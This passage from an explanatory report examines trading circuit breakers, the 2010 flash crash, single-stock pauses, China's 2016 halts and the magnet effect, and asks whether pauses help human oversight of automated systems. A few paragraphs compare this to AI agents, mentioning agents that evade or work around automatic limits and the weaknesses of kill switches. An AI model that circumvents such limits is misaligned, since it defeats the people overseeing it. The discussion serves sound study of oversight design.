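The alternative is to use human judgement when people have time for it. A trading firm can spend a week studying its program's past losses and decide that a loss of $500,000 would almost certainly mean a fault. Software then stops the program within a fraction of a second of losses reaching that limit. After each stop, staff investigate the cause and decide whether the limit was too tight, too loose or set on the wrong measure.

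Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, explains the reasoning behind the trading rule using the electrical device it is named after. An engineer chooses in advance how much current a system can safely carry. When the breaker trips, users temporarily lose the system, but the engineer accepts the outage because lasting damage would be worse.

This arrangement can stop a runaway program long before anyone understands what is wrong with it. Its critics, however, have good replies.

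Automatic limits catch only failures that somebody foresaw. A $10,000 cap on each payment would not stop an agent from sending the wrong supplier 100 payments of $9,900. A daily cap on the total would, but neither cap would stop the agent from deleting the company's records. Traders could also evade a limit, much as the DeepMind proposal expects AI agents to do. Subrahmanyam points out that trading algorithms could split orders so that the price moves too slowly to trip a circuit breaker.

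Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same difficulty for kill switches. An automatic shutdown requires somebody to specify its triggers in advance, which will often be impossible for agents in unfamiliar situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has taken irreversible steps. A person with a manual switch doesn't need preset triggers and can stop a system simply because something looks wrong, which is a good reason to keep people involved even if they are slow.

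Limits also stop sound activity, since bad news about a company can set off a price trigger just as a malfunction can. Moser adds that designers tend to overlook uses they did not plan for. Futures traders, for instance, rely on prices from the stock market, so a halt in share trading deprives them of information and may stop them offsetting a loss in one market with a gain in the other.

How much this matters depends on where people set the limit:

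yearly benefit = (faults per year × loss avoided per fault) − (needless stops per year × cost of each)

In a hypothetical case, a program develops a serious fault once every five years and would lose $10 million each time. A limit that stops the program once it has lost $500,000 avoids $9.5 million per fault, or $1.9 million a year. If ordinary bad days also trigger the limit 12 times a year, and each needless stop costs $50,000 in missed business, the limit still saves $1.3 million a year. Tightening it to $100,000 avoids only another $80,000 a year in fault losses. If the tighter limit causes 100 needless stops a year, the firm ends up about $3 million a year worse off than with no limit. This calculation works only for faults whose frequency and cost people can estimate, which excludes failures they haven't thought of.

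Finally, somebody has to decide when to restart after a pause. Exchanges have usually given a person some part in that decision. In the 1980s, when buy and sell orders for a share became badly unbalanced, the specialist, the market maker responsible for that share on the exchange, could ask for a halt. As Moser describes, the specialist then gathered information from outside the trading floor, worked out a new price and reopened the market by trading at it. A specialist who got the price wrong risked losing money.

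With an automatic limit, people therefore no longer have to notice the fault and stop the program while losses mount. They still have to understand the problem and decide what to do, but they can do so much more safely while the program is idle. Idle time is also expensive, and staff under pressure to restart the program may do so before they know what went wrong. Supporters and critics of slowing can agree on an automatic stop and still disagree about how long it should last and what a person must establish before it ends.

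### The questions on which the views part

Evidence could help settle several remaining disagreements. For each one, the table gives a question, the findings that would favour slowing machines to improve oversight, and the findings that would count against it.

| Question | Findings in favour | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the pause: what do people do while trading is stopped? | They find faults, correct orders or change their programs before trading resumes | They wait or withdraw, and the programs resume unchanged |
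| Rushing: do traders sell sooner because a halt is near? | Selling is no faster than in similar falls without a halt rule | Selling speeds up near the trigger by more than the fall itself explains |
| Displacement: does activity move elsewhere when a halt covers only part of a market? | Trading elsewhere stays calm, or the halt covers it too | Selling moves to markets that are still open and disrupts them |
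| Small delays: do speed bumps and order-rate limits help anyone supervise? | Staff detect or correct more faults once the throttle is in place | Spreads or trading costs change, but supervision does not |
| Stopping in time: can people halt a runaway system before most of the damage is done? | In real incidents, people with more time stopped the system sooner or limited the loss | Most of the loss came before anyone could have acted, or people had time and did not stop it |
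| Quality of review: do reviewers decide better when they have longer? | They catch more planted errors without rejecting more sound actions | Their accuracy stays the same, or they approve by reflex at any pace |
| Transfer to AI agents: do results from trading hold for them? | Agents and their overseers respond to halts and limits much as traders and trading firms do | Agents anticipate the limits, work around them or fail in ways that no trading rule covers |

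## What happens while trading is paused

The case for slowing machines depends on people doing something useful with the time. During the US crash of 6 May 2010, two very different kinds of pause occurred within minutes of each other. An exchange stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. Many trading firms' programs also stopped, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. While they were deciding, the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed.

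### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published the main official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the same afternoon using records that include an account number for every trade in E-mini S&P 500 futures. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 at the time.

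Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was a hedge against a fall in the shares the group owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Under this rule, the program sold faster as the market became more frantic. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a paper by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reports that traders exchanged about 74,000 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. At nine per cent of volume, the program would have sold about 1,300 contracts a minute in the first period and 4,500 in the second. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. The fund group had once taken more than five hours to sell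 as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that did consider price.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic mechanism called stop logic paused the market. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and each one that executes can push the price down to the next. Stop logic halted matching when such a chain would have moved the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause.

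| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund group's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low and stop logic pauses it |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:45:52 | The New York Stock Exchange switches Procter & Gamble shares to manual trading |
| 2:46:10 | It does the same for Accenture, a consulting company |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble reaches its low of $39.37 |
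| 2:47:54 | Accenture trades at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its price before the crash |

The fund group's share of the blame is disputed. CME Group pointed out in its reply to the official findings that the fund group made less than 5 per cent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders.

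### Why the future recovered after five seconds

Three possible explanations for the turn at 2:45 have different implications for oversight. People may have looked at the market and judged the price absurd. Programs may have refilled the order book while matching was suspended. Or the selling may have run out, in which case the pause did nothing.

The trading records are strong evidence against the last of these. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the day's 15,422 accounts by behaviour. The 1,276 accounts they call fundamental sellers sold much more than they bought over the day. In the minutes around the low, these accounts sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, and they kept selling heavily as the price began to rise.

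The price recovered while the fund group's program, which is central to the official account, was selling more than twice as fast as it had before 2:45. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, at an average of about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at nearly 7,000 a minute.

Five seconds is too short for much human judgement, though it is hard to rule out entirely. An experienced trader who had been watching the price fall for 13 minutes might have had an order ready and sent it during the pause. Nobody could have discovered in five seconds why the market was falling. People had more time to act during the 23-minute recovery that followed, and some may well have bought then because they had decided that shares were cheap.

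CME Group argued that the pause worked by "mustering liquidity", meaning that it gave new orders time to reach the order book. Even a few seconds could matter. If no new buy orders had arrived, the fundamental sellers alone, at 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, would have used up the remaining 1,050 in three to six seconds, which is about as long as the pause lasted.

However, CME Group was defending its own safeguard, and the account-level data cannot confirm its explanation. The data cover only completed trades, and no trades took place during the five-second pause, so they do not show who entered or cancelled orders then. They do show who bought afterwards. Some of the buyers were fundamental buyers, the accounts that built up holdings over the day. Most of the rest belonged to a mixed group of 5,808 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues call opportunistic traders. Some of these traders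 probably bought futures and sold the matching shares to profit from the gap between the two prices, a strategy that traders usually automate. The 16 high-frequency accounts were, if anything, reducing their holdings as the price rose.

Most plausibly, low prices attracted buyers, programs placed most of the early orders, and the pause gave those orders time to accumulate before more selling hit them. This is uncertain because stop logic acts only when a price is plunging, so it will often coincide with a low, and nobody can observe what the E-mini would have done without it. Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by an auction. They argue that a pause makes traders supply liquidity together instead of racing one another, a benefit that does not require anyone to understand what has gone wrong.

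The fund group's staff had a chance to oversee the program, but the published accounts do not establish whether they considered doing so. They might have noticed the pause and deliberately let the program continue, since they still wanted the hedge and the price was improving. The pause did not require them to decide anything, because the program resumed when the market did.

### When firms' own systems stopped

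At trading firms, by contrast, a person had to decide what happened after a pause. Many market makers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set thresholds. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), traders then had to assess the risks of starting again.

According to the official findings, which drew on interviews with the firms, staff checked whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of faulty data, how much the firm had gained or lost, and whether its systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm that had bought and resold shares with only one of the two trades. Because prices were falling in so many markets at once, some firms feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware".

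Some of them then widened their spreads or offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. The regulators gave no total for the whole market, but they examined 12 high-frequency firms more closely. Six of these cut back after the broad market reached its low. Two largely stopped at about 2:47 and stayed out for the rest of the day, while the other four returned after one to 21 minutes. Some market makers switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only a few of their usual securities.

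With so few buyers left, the only bids available for some sell orders were stub quotes. These were token bids, sometimes of a single cent, that market makers posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors, including some whose stop orders had turned into market orders as prices fell.

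According to the official account, the loss of market makers was central to what happened to individual shares. Other changes contributed. Brokers who normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead, and orders moved away from the New York Stock Exchange when it slowed trading.

Within each firm, human oversight worked fairly well. Software detected the problem and stopped the program. Staff looked for an explanation, found none, and kept the program off because they could not tell how dangerous it was to continue. A cautious supervisor of any automated system might do the same. But each firm was deciding about its own losses, and an empty order book mostly hurt other people, so better oversight of each program made the market as a whole work worse.

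People also corrected some of the damage afterwards. Moise and Flaherty (2017) note in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that the exchanges met after the close and agreed to cancel every trade at least 60 per cent away from its 2:40 price. Someone who had sold a share worth $50 at 2:40 got it back only if it had sold for $20 or less. The review covered trades that the exchanges could still undo, and it reversed more mistakes than any decision made during the crash.

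### What five-minute pauses do to prices

The single-stock pauses that US regulators introduced in June 2010 are better evidence of what pauses usually do than one afternoon is, because there are many more of them. They also last long enough for a person to read the news, telephone a colleague and change an order.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, collected all 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange from June 2010 to June 2014. Of these, 400 occurred under the original rule and 1,113 under Limit Up-Limit Down, which began to replace it in April 2013. The difficulty is that a share pauses only after an extreme price move, and extreme moves have effects of their own. Hautsch and Horvath therefore looked for similar moves in the same shares before June 2010, when no pause would have followed, and compared the two sets of episodes. The method, called difference-in-differences,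 takes the change around the pauses and subtracts the change around the earlier moves:

effect of pause = (after − before, with a pause) − (after − before, without one)

Hautsch and Horvath found that pauses tended to break the price trend. Traders placed orders against the direction of the earlier move, and these orders stayed in the order book longer than those placed at other times. Hautsch and Horvath also calculated the price at which the waiting orders would have traded at each point in the pause. This price was a useful guide to the actual price after trading resumed, so the orders contained information about value.

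Volatility and trading volume were higher for up to 30 minutes after trading resumed than after similar price moves that led to no pause, and spreads were wider. The pause probably brings the price closer to what the share is worth, but investors who trade soon afterwards pay more to trade.

The hypothetical price settled soon after the pause began, which led Hautsch and Horvath to suggest that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts. If people had used the five minutes to investigate and then act, important revisions would probably have continued until near the end. Early convergence looks more like programs responding at once, or traders who had already made up their minds. This evidence is indirect, since a person can also enter an order quickly, and someone who investigates and finds nothing wrong will not change the order book.

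In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about volatility. Working at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, they studied halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, although spreads again widened. The halts did not harm price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price into line with the available information.

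The two results can both be true. Suppose that a share's price typically swings by 2 per cent a minute just before a pause and by 1.2 per cent a minute just after it, a fall of 40 per cent. If the swings die down to 0.8 per cent after similar moves with no pause, the share is 50 per cent more volatile after the pause than it would have been without one. The European result corresponds to the fall from 2 to 1.2, and Hautsch and Horvath's to the gap between 1.2 and 0.8. Differences between the markets may also matter, since European exchanges set their own triggers and often switch straight to an auction. The comparison with similar unpaused moves is more useful for judging whether a pause helps, although in this case it relies on episodes from an earlier period.

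The older studies that Hautsch and Horvath review also have mixed results. Corwin and Lipson (2000) and Christie and colleagues (2002) found wider spreads and higher volatility for at least two hours after US trading halts. Zimmermann (2013) found that interruptions on the German trading system Xetra reduced uncertainty about prices. Brogaard and Roshak (2015) found that Nasdaq's pauses made extreme price moves smaller, but that prices then responded too little to news.

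The European data also include rare evidence of what traders choose to do during a halt. Many European shares trade on several exchanges, and a halt on the main one did not always stop trading on the others. Even where trading could continue, activity fell drastically. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker and attribute it to investors waiting for the main exchange's auction to set a price. Some of those investors may have been studying the company while they waited, and others may have been programs that no longer had the price they depended on.

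### Two million chances to intervene

The only decision Limit Up-Limit Down leaves to the exchange's judgement is whether to pause trading in a share that is in a straddle state, meaning that one of its quotes is outside the price band. Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, counted how often each kind of event occurred. Their main results cover a period of just under four months after the rule took full effect.

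Researchers found more than two million straddle states among smaller companies' shares and less-traded funds, an average of at least one per second of trading. No exchange could have a person consider each one, and most ended on their own within five minutes. More than 8,000 lasted longer, about half of them for over 30 minutes. Even if software had passed only these 8,000 or so to staff, they would have had to review roughly 100 a day.

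Pauses were rarer. They occurred on only 18 per cent of days in large companies' shares and the most heavily traded funds, but every day among the other securities. Trading in large companies' shares paused less often than under the simpler 2010 rule, while trading in smaller companies' shares paused more often. A disproportionate number of events came in the first 15 minutes of trading, so anyone reviewing them would have been busiest just after the market opened.

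After a pause, prices tended to return to the band that had applied before it. Moise and Flaherty take this as a sign that many pauses followed a brief shortage of orders rather than a real change in the company's value. Most limit states, the 15-second stage before a pause, ended without leading to one. These results suggest that the rule often gives liquidity time to return, which can happen without human involvement.

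One of Moise and Flaherty's measures, cancelled trades, is more relevant to oversight, because exchanges might need to cancel fewer trades as clearly erroneous if pauses helped people catch bad orders. They found no overall reduction compared with the period of the 2010 rule. This does not support the idea that the newer design made mistakes easier to catch, but the test is weak because the earlier rule also paused shares and the database does not separate erroneous trades from those cancelled for other reasons.

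The exchanges recorded a reason for each pause, most often a "liquidity gap", but they used the term in different ways, so the records cannot reliably separate a thin order book from a malfunction. Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1998) found that prices on the New York Stock Exchange tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts for news, but to reverse after halts for an imbalance of orders. Someone who learned the cause during the pause would therefore have had good reason to act differently.

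### Fifteen minutes in March 2020

The four market-wide halts of March 2020 lasted three times as long, and everyone already knew the main cause of the crisis. The coronavirus pandemic was spreading, and governments were closing large parts of the economy.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
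| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

On three of the four days the index closed below the 7 per cent trigger, so the halt did not end the decline. This doesn't prove that the halts failed, because they are not meant to prevent a fall that reflects real news. An industry working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, and the SEC considered its study when it made the rule permanent. However, four halts within eight trading days are a very small sample. The comparison also has the same problem as with single shares, because volatility after a record fall would probably have eased at some point anyway.

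The halt on 16 March began one second after the market opened. Investors had had all night to consider the news, so another 15 minutes can have added little to their understanding of it. The extra time may have been more useful for practical checks, such as whether a firm had enough cash, whether its programs were using correct prices, or whether every exchange had stopped trading. Exchanges and regulators made that last check on conference calls. The staff on those calls were supervising the halt and did not need to work out whether a faulty program had caused the fall.

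Halts have continued to occur in sharp declines since then. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reported that a circuit breaker in Seoul tripped twice on 23 June 2026, when South Korea's main share index fell by nearly 10 per cent during the day. The first halt did not settle the market for long.

### Records that would show what people did

Nearly all of this research measures prices, spreads and orders. The main exception is the interviews after the 2010 crash, which covered one extraordinary day and relied on what firms chose to tell the regulators. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders mostly stayed inactive or withdrew during the 1997 halt, but their order data don't show whether inactive traders were using the time to think.

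Order records contain some of the missing information. CME Group now requires firms to mark each order as manual or automated. Since 2018, EU rules have required exchanges to record whether a person or an algorithm made the investment decision behind an order, and which was responsible for executing it. With these labels, a researcher could count how many of the orders arriving during a pause come from people, and test whether those orders move the price closer to its later level than automated orders do.

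Labels on orders would still miss decisions that produce no order, such as leaving a program off. To cover those decisions, a study would need the firms' internal logs showing when an alarm sounded, who responded, what they checked, whether they changed the program's settings, and who approved the restart. It would also need a later judgement on whether the program had been faulty. Without that judgement, a firm that restarted a sound program after two minutes would seem more careless than a firm that needlessly kept a sound program off all day.

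A study of whether trading pauses help staff catch problems could use Limit Up-Limit Down to compare limit states that clear just before the 15-second deadline with those that just miss it and lead to a pause. Shares in both groups have usually had similar trouble, although those that recovered in time were probably in slightly better condition. If staff found more faults or corrected more orders in the minutes after a pause than in the minutes after a limit state that cleared just in time, the extra time would be the most likely reason.

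## Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A pause may also change how people trade before it begins. Subrahmanyam predicted that traders who fear being shut out will sell early and push the price towards the trigger, which is known as the magnet effect. China withdrew its market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, and many commentators blamed this effect. Studies of the effect in China, US futures, European shares and the laboratory have produced conflicting results.

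### China's four days with a circuit breaker

The CSI 300, an index of 300 major shares listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 per cent between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission responded with a rule for market-wide halts, which took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5 per cent from its previous close in either direction, trading in shares and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. A move of 7 per cent would end trading for the day.

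The index fell through both triggers on the first trading day and again three days later.

| Date | Falls 5 per cent | Trading resumes | Falls 7 per cent | Trading time lost after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. | About 1½ hours |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. | About 3½ hours |

Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* reports that trading volume surged to its highest of the day after the first halt on 4 January. William Wong, head of sales trading at a Hong Kong brokerage, said that investors had "rushed to the door" because they feared a further fall. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), regulators argued after that day that the system protected investors and calmed markets, but that traders needed time to adapt and the rule needed fine-tuning. On 7 January investors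 could trade for only about 13 minutes, and the regulators suspended the rule from the next day. The market had lost more than 10 per cent of its value in four days.

Traders also had a reason to sell that was unrelated to the halt. *Overseas Trading Second China Halt Sends Global Markets Spiraling* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2016) notes that the fall on 7 January came after China's central bank set the yuan's reference rate at its lowest against the dollar since March 2011. Share prices might have dropped sharply that morning under any trading rule.

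### Price jumps near the Chinese trigger

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines index futures as the CSI 300 approached the 5 per cent trigger, using 624 minutes of data from the four days. The researchers measured the index's distance from the trigger each minute and tested whether it predicted how futures prices moved in the next minute.

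CSI 300 futures were not significantly more likely to fall when the index was close to the trigger for a halt. The futures price fell in only about half of the minutes when the index was within one percentage point of the trigger. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either.

Sudden price jumps, however, became more common as the index neared the trigger, although there were only ten in the whole sample. The average chance of a jump in any minute was 1.6 per cent, and it rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point the index moved closer to the trigger. Volume rose and spreads widened, while the number of contracts on offer at the best prices hardly changed. This is roughly what a rush would look like, with more people wanting to trade at once while those willing to trade with them mostly stayed in the market.

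Jian and colleagues repeated the calculation for 19 to 26 June 2015, when the index twice fell more than 5 per cent but no halt rule existed. Distance from the hypothetical trigger did not significantly predict jumps that week, so they concluded that the halt rule was the more likely cause of the jumps in January.

That contrast is weaker than it appears. The coefficient on distance, which is more negative when jumps cluster near the trigger, was −10.9 with the rule and −4.9 without it. The published significance levels imply standard errors of about 3.8 and 3.3, so the difference of 6 has a standard error of about 5 and could easily be due to chance. For futures on the SSE 50, an index of large Shanghai companies, the coefficient was instead more negative in the week without a halt rule.

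Jian and colleagues also left out all trading after the first halt on each day because it was no longer comparable. Their results therefore do not cover the rapid falls from 5 to 7 per cent that made the episode famous.

Other research on the same four days mostly supports a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found evidence of it in both the index and individual shares. Chinese shares also have their own daily price limits, and a small group of shares rose to their upper limit during the collapse. On one measure, the magnet effect of that upper limit became six times as strong as the index came within about 3 per cent of a market-wide halt, which suggests that some buyers were rushing too.

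Wang, Kim and colleagues concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025) that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and contributed to higher volatility. A 2016 study by Hao, however, applied a difference-in-differences method to intraday data and found no magnet effect. Among the studies of market-wide halts that Sifat and Mohamad review in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (2020), Hao's is the only one they list with a negative result.

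### How a halt can raise volatility without panic

In Subrahmanyam's model, traders rush because they have an outside need to trade. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a halt can also destabilise a market whose investors simply disagree about what shares are worth. An earlier draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through a numerical example.

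The example follows one share over one trading day. Optimists own 90 per cent of all wealth. Pessimists own the rest and expect the share's underlying value to grow by 2 percentage points a day less than optimists expect. News moves that value by about 3 per cent on a typical day. If the price falls 5 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day.

While the market is open, the share price is an average of what the optimists and pessimists think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. They can do this safely because they can sell a few whenever bad news arrives.

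Optimists who have borrowed to buy shares can't sell them once trading stops, and further bad news could leave them owing more than the shares are worth. They therefore all sell shares before the halt to repay their loans, and the pessimists have to buy those shares. The price must then drop to the pessimists' valuation, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

Investors anticipate this, and the optimists start to cut their borrowing before the price reaches the trigger. Volatility rises because bad news now lowers the price both by making the share worth less and by bringing the halt nearer. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility reaches 6 per cent at the trigger, compared with about 3 per cent in the same market without a halt rule. Three-quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5 per cent, because a halt would leave investors unable to trade for less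 time.

Higher volatility in turn makes a halt more likely. For a price that moves randomly with no trend, the chance of reaching a trigger is:

chance = 2 × Φ(−*d* / (σ × √*t*))

Here *d* is the distance to the trigger in per cent, σ is the daily volatility, *t* is the fraction of the day remaining, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. With the price 1 per cent above the trigger and a quarter of the day left, the chance of reaching the trigger is about 50 per cent if volatility is 3 per cent and 66 per cent if it is 4.5 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because volatility in the model is 4.5 per cent only at the trigger.

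Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that the halt raises volatility most when there are few pessimists. The normal price is then close to the optimists' valuation, so it has further to fall.

A halt can nevertheless make investors better off overall. Some people trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, and a halt stops them from making more bad bets. Others trade to share risk, for example by selling to somebody who can better afford a loss, and a halt prevents these useful trades. In the published article, Chen and colleagues conclude that a halt can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on which motive matters more. Their basic model starts with a market that works well, so it leaves out the benefit Greenwald and Stein described, that a halt lets buyers see and respond to an imbalance of orders.

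### The test in US futures

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the four economists tested the model. They used records of individual trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from its nearest circuit breaker. Consistent with the model, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a breaker, and large downward moves became more likely. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market came to the trigger.

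The approach benefits from using thousands of hours in which no halt occurred. But the distance to the trigger also measures how far the market has fallen since the previous close. If large falls make markets turbulent anyway, the same pattern would appear without a circuit breaker. Chen himself saw no obvious signs of market dysfunction as the index neared its trigger in March 2020.

Chen concludes that regulators should set triggers further away in markets that are normally more volatile, which China did not do. They should also look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone.

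### European shares that slowed down

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found the opposite pattern in 3,271 short interruptions to trading in individual shares on Xetra in Germany and BME in Spain between 2011 and 2015. As prices approached the trigger, traders became less aggressive, trading activity decreased and volatility eased. Falling prices began to reverse before the interruption.

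These results held whether high-frequency traders were more or less active, and whether or not the exchange disclosed the price limits. Traders cannot easily time a rush to a limit they do not know, so if fear of reaching a limit made them hurry, trading should have sped up more when the limits were public.

The way such interruptions start may help explain the slowdown. Sifat and Mohamad write that the exchange stops continuous trading when the next trade would be priced outside a set range. One large order in a thin book could therefore cause an interruption in a fairly calm market, before anyone had a chance to rush.

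### Closure and temporary halts in the laboratory

The experiment by Ackert and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because they chose which markets had halts. They ran nine markets with eight traders each, nearly all of them master's students at Georgia Tech. The traders bought and sold certificates in three-minute periods, and the certificates paid uncertain dividends. Traders kept a tenth of their trading profits.

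In three of the markets, a large price move could end trading for the rest of the period. In another three, it could stop trading for 30 seconds. The other three had no halts. A move of 5 to 10 per cent from a reference price gave a 50 per cent chance of a halt, and a larger move gave a 90 per cent chance. An experimenter drew a card to decide whether trading would halt.

| Rule | Trades per minute while open | Average time open, of 180 seconds |
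|---|---|---|
| Closure for the rest of the period | 2.6 | 88 seconds |
| Temporary halt of 30 seconds | 1.9 | 160 seconds |
| No halts | 1.8 | 180 seconds |

The threat of closure raised the pace of trading by nearly 40 per cent, while the threat of a temporary halt had almost no effect. Ackert and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted only trades before the first interruption. They could otherwise have been misled because closures cut out the slow final minutes of a period, which might have accounted for part of the difference. The difference was clearest in periods when two of the eight traders had private information about the dividend, and uninformed traders hurried as well.

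The traders' own accounts agree with these figures. Many of those facing closure said they had tried to trade sooner. Nobody facing a temporary halt said this, and several said the break gave them time to think. One used it to "prepare a strategy". This is some of the only direct testimony that people used a pause to reconsider their decisions, but it comes from students trading by voice with small sums at stake.

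### What might explain the split

Of the 33 studies in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, 21 report a magnet effect. This count is weak evidence about market-wide halts because most of the studies concern daily price limits on single shares or futures. In addition, 12 of the studies used only end-of-day data, which cannot show what traders did in the minutes before a limit was reached. Evidence for the effect is weaker in futures than in shares. In US Treasury bond futures, Arak and Cook found a mild repellent effect, with prices tending to move away from the limit.

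Differences in the halts themselves may explain more.

| Setting | How long trading stops | Trading near the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | More jumps and higher volume |
| New York, October 1997 | 30 minutes, then the rest of the day | Buyers cancelled orders |
| US index futures, 2013–2020 | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day after a 20 per cent fall | Higher volatility and volume |
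| Nasdaq shares, 2010–2014 | 5 minutes | Evidence of a magnet effect |
| German and Spanish shares, 2011–2015 | A short interruption | Slower and calmer |
| Laboratory closure | The rest of the period | Faster |
| Laboratory temporary halt | 30 seconds | No change |

The length of a halt may explain whether traders rush to sell before it, since they can lose more money when they are stuck for longer. The laboratory results support this explanation, as does the model by Chen and colleagues, in which a halt lasts for the rest of the day. Clapham's results also fit. Nasdaq is the exception. Sifat and Mohamad report that Hautsch and Horvath found a magnet effect there before pauses of only five minutes. A short pause may reduce the incentive to rush without removing it.

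Traders may care less about the length of a halt than about whether they will get another chance to trade. On 4 January 2016, Chinese investors knew that trading would resume after 15 minutes, but that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. New York had a similar rule in 1997. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and the index reached the next trigger 24 minutes later, which closed the market early. The laboratory experiment cannot show whether length or finality matters more, because its closures were both longer and final for that period. Researchers could separate the two by comparing a long halt with a guaranteed reopening to a short halt with some risk of closure.

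The distance between triggers affects the chance of a second halt even if nobody rushes to sell. When trading resumed in China on 4 January, 93 minutes of the 240-minute trading day remained. If the index typically moves 3 per cent a day, the formula above gives a 28 per cent chance of it falling another two percentage points, to the second trigger, in that time. The first two triggers under the current US rule are six points apart, and the chance of falling that far in the same time would be about 0.1 per cent.

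The narrow gap does not explain why the index fell so fast. At the same level of volatility, the chance of it falling two points within seven minutes would be only about 1 in 10,000. But the market was clearly far more volatile than usual, and everyone who had decided to sell during the halt could act as soon as it ended. A surge of selling after a halt can come from news, orders held back by the halt, or fear of another halt.

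According to CFA Institute, some critics blamed the individual investors who dominate China's market, who they argued panic when a halt stops them from selling. But a price can also move towards a limit because a few large traders benefit from reaching it, without any fear among small investors. Chen and Gao (2017) used account records from the Shenzhen exchange and found that large investors tended to buy shares on the day the price hit its daily 10 per cent upper limit and sell them the next day. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes this as a strategy in which speculators push the price up to the limit and then profit from selling. That strategy concerns rising prices, though, and would not explain a rush to sell.

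The risk of losing the rest of the trading day is the best supported of these explanations, with evidence from both an experiment and real markets. The evidence does not show how much a guaranteed reopening would help when the halt is long.

### Telling a rush from a fall that was coming anyway

A market that reaches a trigger has just fallen a long way, and whatever caused the fall may still be pushing prices down. Volatility also tends to stay high after a large fall. Faster trading near a trigger is therefore weak evidence that the trigger itself sped up trading.

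Selecting only the falls that ended in a halt creates another problem. Suppose prices move completely at random, and a researcher lines up hundreds of price paths at the moment each one first reaches the trigger. The paths that turned back are missing. Provided they began far enough away, the average distance from the trigger *s* minutes earlier is roughly:

average distance = 1.6 × σ × √*s*

This time σ is the typical price movement in one minute. If σ is 0.1 per cent, the average path is 0.32 per cent from the trigger four minutes before the halt and 0.16 per cent from it one minute before. It covers the first half of that distance in three minutes and the second half in one. The price therefore seems to speed up as it nears the trigger, although no trader has reacted to the trigger.

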